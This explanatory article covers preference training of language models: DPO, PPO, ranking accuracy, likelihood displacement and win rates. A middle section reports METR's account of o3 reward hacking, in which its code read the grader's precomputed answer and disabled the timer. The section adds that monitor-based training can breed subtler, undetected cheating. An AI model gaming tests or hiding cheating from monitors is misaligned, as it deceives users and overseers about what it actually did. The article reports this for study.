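# Does learning to judge responses teach a language model to write them? Ranking, generation and the difference between DPO and PPO

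## Judging and generating with the same language model

Preference training is a stage in building a large language model. The model learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has marked one response to a prompt as better than another. This stage usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Two of the best-known methods are direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model using scores for responses it has just written. Both methods use judgments about which response is better to train the model to write better responses. "Judging" can mean several things for a language model, and how the judgments improve its writing depends on which meaning applies.

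### From next-token probabilities to text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

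The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, so it would appear about 34% of the time if one sampled many times. A program can also compute this probability for any text, including a response that a person wrote, without sampling anything. Researchers can then use it as a score to see how a generator ranks two given responses.

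A long, careful answer can easily be less probable than a short, poor one, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so adding tokens never raises the product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003, and a 200-token response has a probability of less than a billionth.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

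A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, but counts only the response tokens in the loss. This makes responses of that kind probable.

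Supervised fine-tuning includes no bad responses, so it gives the model no information about how much worse an alternative would be. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the better response from each comparison. This did not make the models significantly more likely to give the better response a higher probability than the worse one.

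A preference pair supplies the missing contrast by matching one prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Before training on such pairs, developers typically freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. They continue training the other copy, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it means the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

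Most of the theory assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that the model then requires them to prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. This is because the odds multiply, and odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 give 3.5 to 1. Real judges may not follow this rule. A group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

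An explicit reward model is a separate network that learns these scores from data. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. Its training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

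### Three ways a model can judge

The simplest test is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher raw probability. Chen and colleagues measured it for four publicly available preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. On one standard set of pairs, the models scored 40% to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Length seems to account for some of this, because the chosen response is usually longer and longer responses tend to have lower raw probabilities. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53% or 54%, but it is unclear how to sample text from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted scores are limited as evidence about generation.

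Another test measures what preference training changed. A model trained with DPO implicitly assigns each response a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. It can also be measured for explicit reward models.

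Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy can give opposite answers about the same model. Take an invented pair with the following probabilities, and β = 0.1:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 × ln(2) = +0.069 |
| Rejected | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.1 × ln(0.75) = −0.029 |

Training doubled the probability of the chosen response and cut that of the rejected one by a quarter. Reward accuracy on this pair is therefore perfect, but ranking accuracy is zero because the policy still produces the rejected response three times for every two times it produces the chosen one. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical measure because users get samples from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. However, 95% of the policy's probability in this example is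 on responses outside the pair, which neither measure covers.

The remaining way to get a judgment is to prompt the model for one. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence by asking for its sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The same method works with "Yes" and "No" after a question about whether a response is correct. Longer judging prompts include two responses and instructions to write a short explanation, followed by a verdict for one of them or a tie. Verdict accuracy is the share of cases in which a model asked to judge a response writes the right verdict.

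A model's verdict on an answer is also generated text, but it responds to a different prompt. Next-token prediction does not force the probability of "Yes", given a question and an answer, to agree with the probability of that answer given the question alone. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this mismatch, called the generator-validator gap. Some of the gap is harmless. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, so a good judge should accept both, but a good generator will use the common name far more often. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, but there is no reason to expect a model to offer them equally often.

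Another of their examples is harder to excuse. The prompt told a model to turn a sentence about uncomfortable boots into an email containing at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a high probability to a short email with only a few placeholders and a lower probability to an email that followed the instruction. When asked to check the emails, the same model correctly rejected the first and accepted the second.

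Rodriguez and colleagues try to separate the harmless part of the gap from the rest. They take the log probability of a response and subtract its log probability when the prompt asks for an *incorrect* answer, which cancels out much of the effect of a phrase being common. The implicit reward also subtracts a baseline, the response's log probability under the reference model. These corrected scores are better evidence about the model's judgment than raw probabilities, but the model still samples from the raw probabilities.

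The two kinds of judgment are still related. In *RankAlign* (2025), the correlation between answer scores and yes-or-no scores was 0.764 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on a task about which category a thing belongs to.

### Measuring what the model writes

Win rate measures generation as the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another model, prefers the model's own sampled response to a baseline's. Formally, it is the average of P(y preferred to y₀ | x) over prompts x, responses y drawn from the policy and responses y₀ drawn from the baseline. Human judgments are costly, and Chen and colleagues note that model judges have their own biases and sometimes miss plain violations of an instruction.

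Zhang and Ranganath give a formal reason to prefer win rate to the accuracy measures. They argue that an evaluation based only on preference data should meet two conditions. It should rise when judges are more likely to prefer the model's response, and it should weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, counting versions that first stretch or compress the preference probabilities. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fail the second condition, since the pairs may consist of responses the model would almost never write. The proof does not cover cases with other evidence of quality, such as a program that tests whether code runs.

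Across different models, good judges tend to be good writers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by their win rate against a version of GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4o, and again by how well their own verdicts on pairs of responses agreed with GPT-4o's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set. These figures exclude more than half of the judging cases, which the researchers discarded because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. Without that filter, the correlation dropped considerably.

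This correlation is not evidence that training a model to judge makes it write better. A larger model with better pretraining will probably do well at both tasks, and that alone could produce the correlation. Liu and colleagues stress that a ranking of many models can be consistent even if each model often rejects its own answers. Testing the effect of training requires experiments that change one model's judging and then look at its writing.

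### Three routes from judging to generating

There are three ways in which such a change could reach the model's writing, and they differ in how much they leave to chance.

DPO uses the same probabilities to judge responses and to generate them. Its loss pushes the implicit reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, which it can do only by changing the policy's response probabilities. Training must therefore have some effect on generation. The direction of that effect is less certain, because DPO in its standard form trains offline on a fixed set of responses, often written by earlier or different models, as Lambert observes, rather than on responses the policy itself would write.

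**Shared weights.** A model can also learn to write verdicts. Judge-only training rewards it for each correct verdict but never for an answer of its own. The loss then depends on the probabilities of tokens such as "A", "B", "Yes" and "No", and of any explanation before them, but not directly on the probability of any answer. Yet the same weights produce verdicts and answers, so a change that helps the model spot a faulty proof might also help it avoid writing one. Or the change might affect only its responses to prompts that ask for a verdict. Only testing the model's own answers can show which happens, because it can't be derived from the loss.

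PPO can use a judge that is separate from the generator. The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This training is online because the responses come from the policy as it changes. The policy must at least occasionally produce a response that the reward model scores above the others, but it does not need to be able to judge responses itself.

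Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI developer Anthropic, were early optimists about this last route. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the skill of the preference model, their name for an explicit reward model, because recognising good behaviour and achieving it should be closely related. Their experiments mostly tested recognition, and the link to achieving good behaviour was a forecast. Models trained on ranked comparisons were much better at picking the superior option than models trained to imitate good examples, though the two did about equally well on pass-or-fail tasks.

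### Recognising bad behaviour and producing it anyway

The distinction matters for safety because a model's verdict on an action may not reliably predict whether it will take that action. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The code o3 wrote searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the mechanism that would have timed the work properly. METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no in 10 out of 10 trials. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its exploits acceptable.

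On another task, telling the model not to cheat barely helped. Most runs still included a plan to cheat after METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended, and 14 of 20 did when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real-world research. METR attributes this to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. If so, the model could judge its cheating correctly all along, but that judgment had too little influence on what training rewarded.

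One remedy is to connect the two by having a model flag cheating and training the policy against the flags. This is the third route, with a monitor as the judge. METR warns that such training discourages the cheating the monitor catches but also rewards subtler cheating that it misses. If the flags then stopped, the developer would have to work out whether the policy had stopped cheating or its cheating had only become harder to detect.

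## What the DPO loss trains and what it leaves undetermined

DPO changes a model's response probabilities directly, but its loss compares only the two responses in each pair. Training can lower that loss by making the chosen response more likely, or by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the second case, the model ranks the pair correctly but mostly writes something else, which may be better or worse than either response.

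### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that developers were already using with PPO. Suppose a reward function r gives a score to every response y to a prompt x. The goal is the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that the reference model rarely writes. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model's score for it was wrong.

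This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert gives the algebra in full. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimising the average of

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β

The last two terms together are −log of the weight π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). These weights do not generally add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z(x), makes them a probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

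π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 by about 148.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

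r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second still contains Z(x), but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the implicit rewards of the policy in training, π_θ, into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

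L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)) )

The expression inside σ is the margin, or the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training takes steps in the direction that lowers the loss, which is

β × σ(reward of rejected − reward of chosen) × [∇ log π_θ(chosen | x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected | x)]

The bracketed term raises the chosen response's log probability and lowers the rejected one's. The weight in front of it is large when the implicit rewards rank the two responses in the wrong order, and shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

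The model does not generate any text during DPO training. For each pair, a program runs the two existing responses through both the policy and the reference model to get four log probabilities. The original recipe samples pairs from the reference model for people to label, but that happens before training starts, and developers can skip it by reusing a public dataset.

### Two policies with the same loss

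Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response A and a rejected response B a probability of 0.10 each. All other text, C, has the remaining 0.80. With β = 0.1, the two trained policies below are equally good according to the DPO loss:

| | Chosen A | Rejected B | All other text C | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The 2% policy | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.9799 | 0.53 | 0.463 |
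| The 20% policy | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.53 | 0.463 |

In the 2% policy, A has a fifth of its reference probability, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(0.2) = −0.161. B has a thousandth of its reference probability, so its reward is −0.691. In the 20% policy, A's probability has almost doubled from the reference, which gives a reward of +0.069, and B's has dropped to a hundredth of its reference value, which gives −0.461. The margin between A and B is 0.53 in both policies. Both have perfect ranking and reward accuracy on this pair, but the 20% policy writes A ten times as often as the 2% policy.

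Only two equations constrain the three unknown probabilities here. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the margin fixes the ratio of A to B. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the loss provides one constraint for two unknown probabilities, and that even the rejected response can become more likely. In the paper's example, with β = 1, a policy reaches the target margin by raising the probability of the chosen response from 0.02 to 0.4 and that of the rejected one from 0.01 to 0.02.

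Each policy in the table is also the exact optimum for some reward function. If we treat C as a single response, its implicit reward in the 2% policy is +0.020, well above A's. That policy would be right if other text were usually better than A. In the 20% policy, C's implicit reward is zero, slightly below A's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 2% policy implies that judges would prefer A to C 45% of the time, and the 20% policy implies 52%. Whether the model should write A rarely or often therefore depends on a small difference in a preference that nobody measured.

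This information was lost in the derivation when Z(x), the only term that involved responses outside the pair, cancelled. The cancellation reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also leaves C out of the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that both probabilities tend to fall because this normalisation is missing.

Much of the margin tends to come from the rejected response, B, because its probability can shrink by any factor, while A's cannot exceed 1. A's probability can therefore rise at most tenfold, which would add only 0.23 to the margin. For the model to predict that judges prefer A 95% of the time, the margin must reach 2.94. Even if A reached a probability of 1, B would have to become about 600 billion times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can keep lowering the loss whatever happens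 to the chosen one.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The 2% policy is an example of likelihood displacement, in which preference training reduces the loss but makes the chosen responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. It calls displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

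They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt, which contained a statement and asked the model to answer in one token whether it agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the lost probability went mostly to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

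Their explanation is that a model turns the text so far into an internal vector, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training on the pair moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". An invented example shows how the effect can arise. Suppose token vectors have only two numbers, one for agreement and one for plainness, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, 0). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which is the vector for "Yes".

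One full step in that direction adds 2 to the score of "Yes", leaves "No" unchanged and subtracts 2 from "Never". If the model started at 70% "No", 20% "Yes" and 10% "Never", it would end at 32% "No", 67% "Yes" and less than 1% "Never". Its preference for "No" over "Never" has risen from 7:1 to about 52:1, yet it now usually answers "Yes". Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example holds fixed.

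Razin and colleagues then found the same problem in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench set. They ranked refusals above responses that complied and used a reward model to break ties. They ran DPO on these pairs solely to make the models refuse. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

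For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Each model had written its own pairs before training, so the drop in refusals was not caused by using another model's responses. Pairs of refusals were not the only cause, because training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the model's internal vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from a general instruction dataset, the chosen responses' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in low-scoring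 groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. This result gives some support to the diagnosis, but having to discard at least 85% of the safety pairs is a major drawback of the remedy.

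### Where the probability goes

Later work has examined which responses gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can move probability to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely. In the related "squeezing effect", almost every response loses probability to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model. It also finds that both responses in the pair become less likely, and that probability falls especially severely for text that was already unlikely.

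If the model's most probable answer is good, squeezing may do little harm. Harm is more likely in mathematics, where few responses are correct and probability taken from a correct one can easily go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies that found DPO tends to worsen performance on maths and reasoning. In open-ended conversation, many answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign there, since DPO has improved general instruction following despite it.

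Longer training can also make the model worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with β = 0.01. Its win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63% became less likely still in each of the next three. The loss alone would not have revealed the problem, because the margin can grow while the model gets worse.

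### Remedies and what they assume

One common remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

Asadi and colleagues restrict how the pair's probabilities can change. One version of their constraint would keep the total probability of A and B at 0.20, which, together with a margin of 0.53, selects the 20% policy. They prove that a family of such constraints makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely at the optimum. In practice, they penalize violations of the constraint rather than enforce it exactly. Their method outperformed DPO on a standard conversation benchmark in tests with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

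*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) brings C back into the loss. It shows that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that keeps the policy near the reference model. The second part needs no labels, yet standard DPO computes it only on labelled pairs. The paper's method, PRO, adds a single "hyper response" that stands for all other text. Its probability is easy to compute because it is 1 minus the combined probability of the labelled responses.

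At PRO's optimum, the chosen response must gain more probability, relative to the reference model, than other text does. The 2% policy does not meet this condition, because A fell to 0.2 times its reference probability and C rose to 1.22 times. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on conversation data, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate dropped substantially, but PRO's stayed roughly level. With Mistral-7B, a stronger model, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2% on a test of following precise instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, their raw win rates were almost the same (19.6% and 19.8%).

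Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also solves a flawed version of the original problem, in which the penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the solution to the flawed problem cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. Such a response very likely exists when the dataset has only two responses per prompt.

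Their alternative, SquaredPO, raises the effective β for a response as its probability falls, so a response at a fifth of its reference probability has five times the usual β. On the Reddit task, SquaredPO's win rate was still 51.0% after four passes. It reduced displacement but did not eliminate it, and after a single pass it was no better than DPO.

Training can also use responses sampled from the current policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on these responses. Suppose the 2% policy put 0.9 of its probability on one strange response that the reference model writes once in a million tries. The DPO loss would still be 0.463, but the KL divergence would be about 12, compared with 0.17 if the text in C had kept its original proportions.

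In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The new samples are unlabelled, so HyPO limits how far the policy drifts but provides no information on whether those samples are good.

These changes to the loss choose among policies that fit the preference data equally well. For example, the pairwise version of PRO treats every comparison between a labelled response and other text as a tie. This is a sensible default when the chosen responses are good, but if they are only the better of two poor attempts, making them more likely may not be an improvement.

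### When correct ranking is enough

DPO's policy is exactly π* if its implicit reward equals the true reward for every possible response, apart from a constant for each prompt. The differences between rewards must be correct, not just their order, because the policy depends on the size of each difference. This requires exact optimisation, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and data that determine the reward of everything the model might write. In the A/B/C example, reliable comparisons between A and C would add the missing equation and determine all three probabilities.

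Song and colleagues consider this pointwise accuracy unrealistic. Supervised training can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data. They ask when that weaker kind of accuracy is enough, and their answer depends on coverage. The reference model, which they assume wrote the data, has global coverage if there is a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) ≤ C_glo × π_ref(y | x) for every policy π, prompt x and response y

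If ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses, the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by at most a constant times C_glo × √ε. The new policy may write a response up to C_glo times as often as the reference model did, so an error that barely affected the average in training can matter much more afterwards.

They prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model never writes the third. Suppose it writes each of the other two half the time, their true rewards are both zero, and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each. With β = 0.1, their probabilities both shrink by about 10%, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to the third response. The policy still ranks the two responses in the data correctly, but it now sometimes writes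 a response that the reference model never writes, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so C_glo is finite. But the condition covers all policies, including one that always writes the reference model's least likely response, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. For responses of a few hundred tokens, that is easily more than a billion, which makes the guarantee almost useless in practice unless the reward error is tiny.

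Song and colleagues prove a similar bound for methods that learn a separate reward model and then sample online, but it requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Online training can enforce that limit because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses and developers can cap the reward model's scores. This bound is never worse than DPO's and can be much better, which is one possible explanation for PPO's advantage in some comparisons.

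Coverage does not always require the best response to appear in the data. In a small simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 numerical features and defined the true reward as a weighted sum of those features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which excluded the best one. DPO made the chosen responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely. This likelihood displacement was desirable because the model had learned which features were good from comparisons among mediocre responses.

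The next version of the experiment had 500 responses and no shared features, so learning about one response gave no information about another. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but it could favour poor ones over the best.

Language models share features across responses, as in the first simulation, but nobody chose those features to match what judges value. "No" and "Never" also share features, and training on that pair made "Yes" more likely.

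Even with good coverage, DPO would also change the policy on prompts where no change is needed. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that already matches human preferences on some prompts but not on others. An unchanged policy has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, and training can almost always lower that loss by moving the policy away from the reference model, even on prompts where the reference model already matches human preferences. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimising DPO's loss brings the policy closer to human preferences on the weak prompts, it must also move the policy further from those preferences on the strong ones. The result also covers many DPO variants, including some that change the penalty.

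## Ranking skill and output quality measured in the same models

Two studies published in 2024 measured ranking and writing in the same models. Chen and colleagues found that DPO hardly improves a model's ranking of response pairs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) found that offline training makes a model better at telling good responses from bad ones, but that the model writes worse responses than one trained online. The two groups scored ranking in different ways, so their findings about it do not necessarily conflict.

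### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues computed ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Most preference-trained models scored below 60%, except on one synthetic dataset, where every model, with or without preference training, scored between 66% and 80%.

DPO barely changed the models' ranking scores. On test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, Tulu 2 7B scored 46.7% before DPO and 46.1% after, and Zephyr 7B went from 46.2% to 46.5%. The developers may have trained these models on other pairs, so this comparison alone does not show whether DPO can teach a model to rank the pairs it trains on.

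Even perfect training might not produce a perfect score, because the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out how an ideal policy would score. Suppose a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A policy that optimises the DPO or PPO objective exactly then satisfies

π*(chosen | x) / π*(rejected | x) = π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

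If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds in its favour by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With β = 1, it only triples them.

They applied this formula to Alpaca Farm, a dataset with four human votes per pair. They did not know every developer's β, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. For the four preference-trained models they compared, the median ideal raw ranking accuracy across these values was 93% to 99%, while the actual accuracy was 40% to 42%. When length-adjusted scores are included, the gap was 19 percentage points for Gemma 7B with length adjustment and 44 to 59 points in every other case.

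The ideal is somewhat generous because the calculation treated a preference as 99.9% certain when all four raters agreed. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds by about 10³⁰. If only 80% of a larger group would have agreed, the factor would be about a million, which is still enough to correct many wrong rankings. The generous assumption therefore probably does not explain most of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Anthropic dataset, using three random seeds for each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each one correctly. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss (the loss on pairs kept out of training), even though the loss had fallen steadily on the pairs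 that stayed in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

### How the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong

DPO can lower its loss on a pair without correcting the ranking because the loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, and m the policy's log-ratio in favour of the chosen one:

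c = log(π_ref(rejected | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) and m = log(π_θ(chosen | x) / π_θ(rejected | x))

The DPO loss for the pair is then −log σ(β(m + c)). The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is at least zero. Since the loss falls as m rises, this happens exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

This is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The loss that a correct ranking requires depends heavily on c, as these values for β = 0.1 show:

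| c | Reference model's odds for the rejected response | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.644 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.0067 |

A loss of 0.5 would correct only pairs with c below about 4.3. Small differences in length can produce odds as extreme as 22,000 to 1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a chosen response 15 tokens longer than the rejected one would have a c of just over 10.

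According to the theorem, a pair with a large c can still be corrected if its loss falls far enough, but in the experiments the model usually began to overfit before that happened. A smaller β makes the threshold easier to meet. With β = 0.01, the loss on a pair with c = 50 only has to fall to 0.474. But a smaller β also lets the policy drift further from the reference model in everything else it writes.

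At the start of training, DPO also gives no extra weight to pairs in the wrong order. The margin is zero for every pair, so the weight on each update, σ(−margin), is 0.5. By the time a pair with c = 50 reaches the correct order, its weight has dropped to 0.0067. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO therefore spends too much of its training on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on the others. Their method drops the reference model from the loss and sets a higher target for pairs in the wrong order. *FocalPO* (2025) does the opposite, concentrating on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

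Whether wrong rankings are worth correcting depends on the pair. In one of the hardest pairs in Chen and colleagues' training data, with a c of 457.6, a user who has been asking about VPN services decides to check some reviews. The rejected response is "You're welcome." and the chosen one is a long paragraph about how to compare VPNs.

A model could offer useful advice in 999 of 1,000 such conversations, write "You're welcome." in the remaining one, and still rank this pair incorrectly. There are so many ways to write a long paragraph of advice that any particular paragraph has a probability far below one in a thousand. Low ranking accuracy on pairs like this is weak evidence that a model writes badly.

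### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

To compare ranking with writing, Chen and colleagues had Pythia 2.8B respond to 500 training prompts at several points during DPO. A GPT-4 judge compared these responses with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The training and test losses were both still falling, so neither reflected the decline in win rate.

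In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied c, the reference model's term in the loss, by a constant γ and trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. When γ is 0, the reference model drops out of the loss, and any loss below 0.693 means the ranking is correct. Larger values of γ make wrong rankings harder to correct. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when γ was at least 1.25. Among models whose weights had moved far from their starting values, those with higher ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates.

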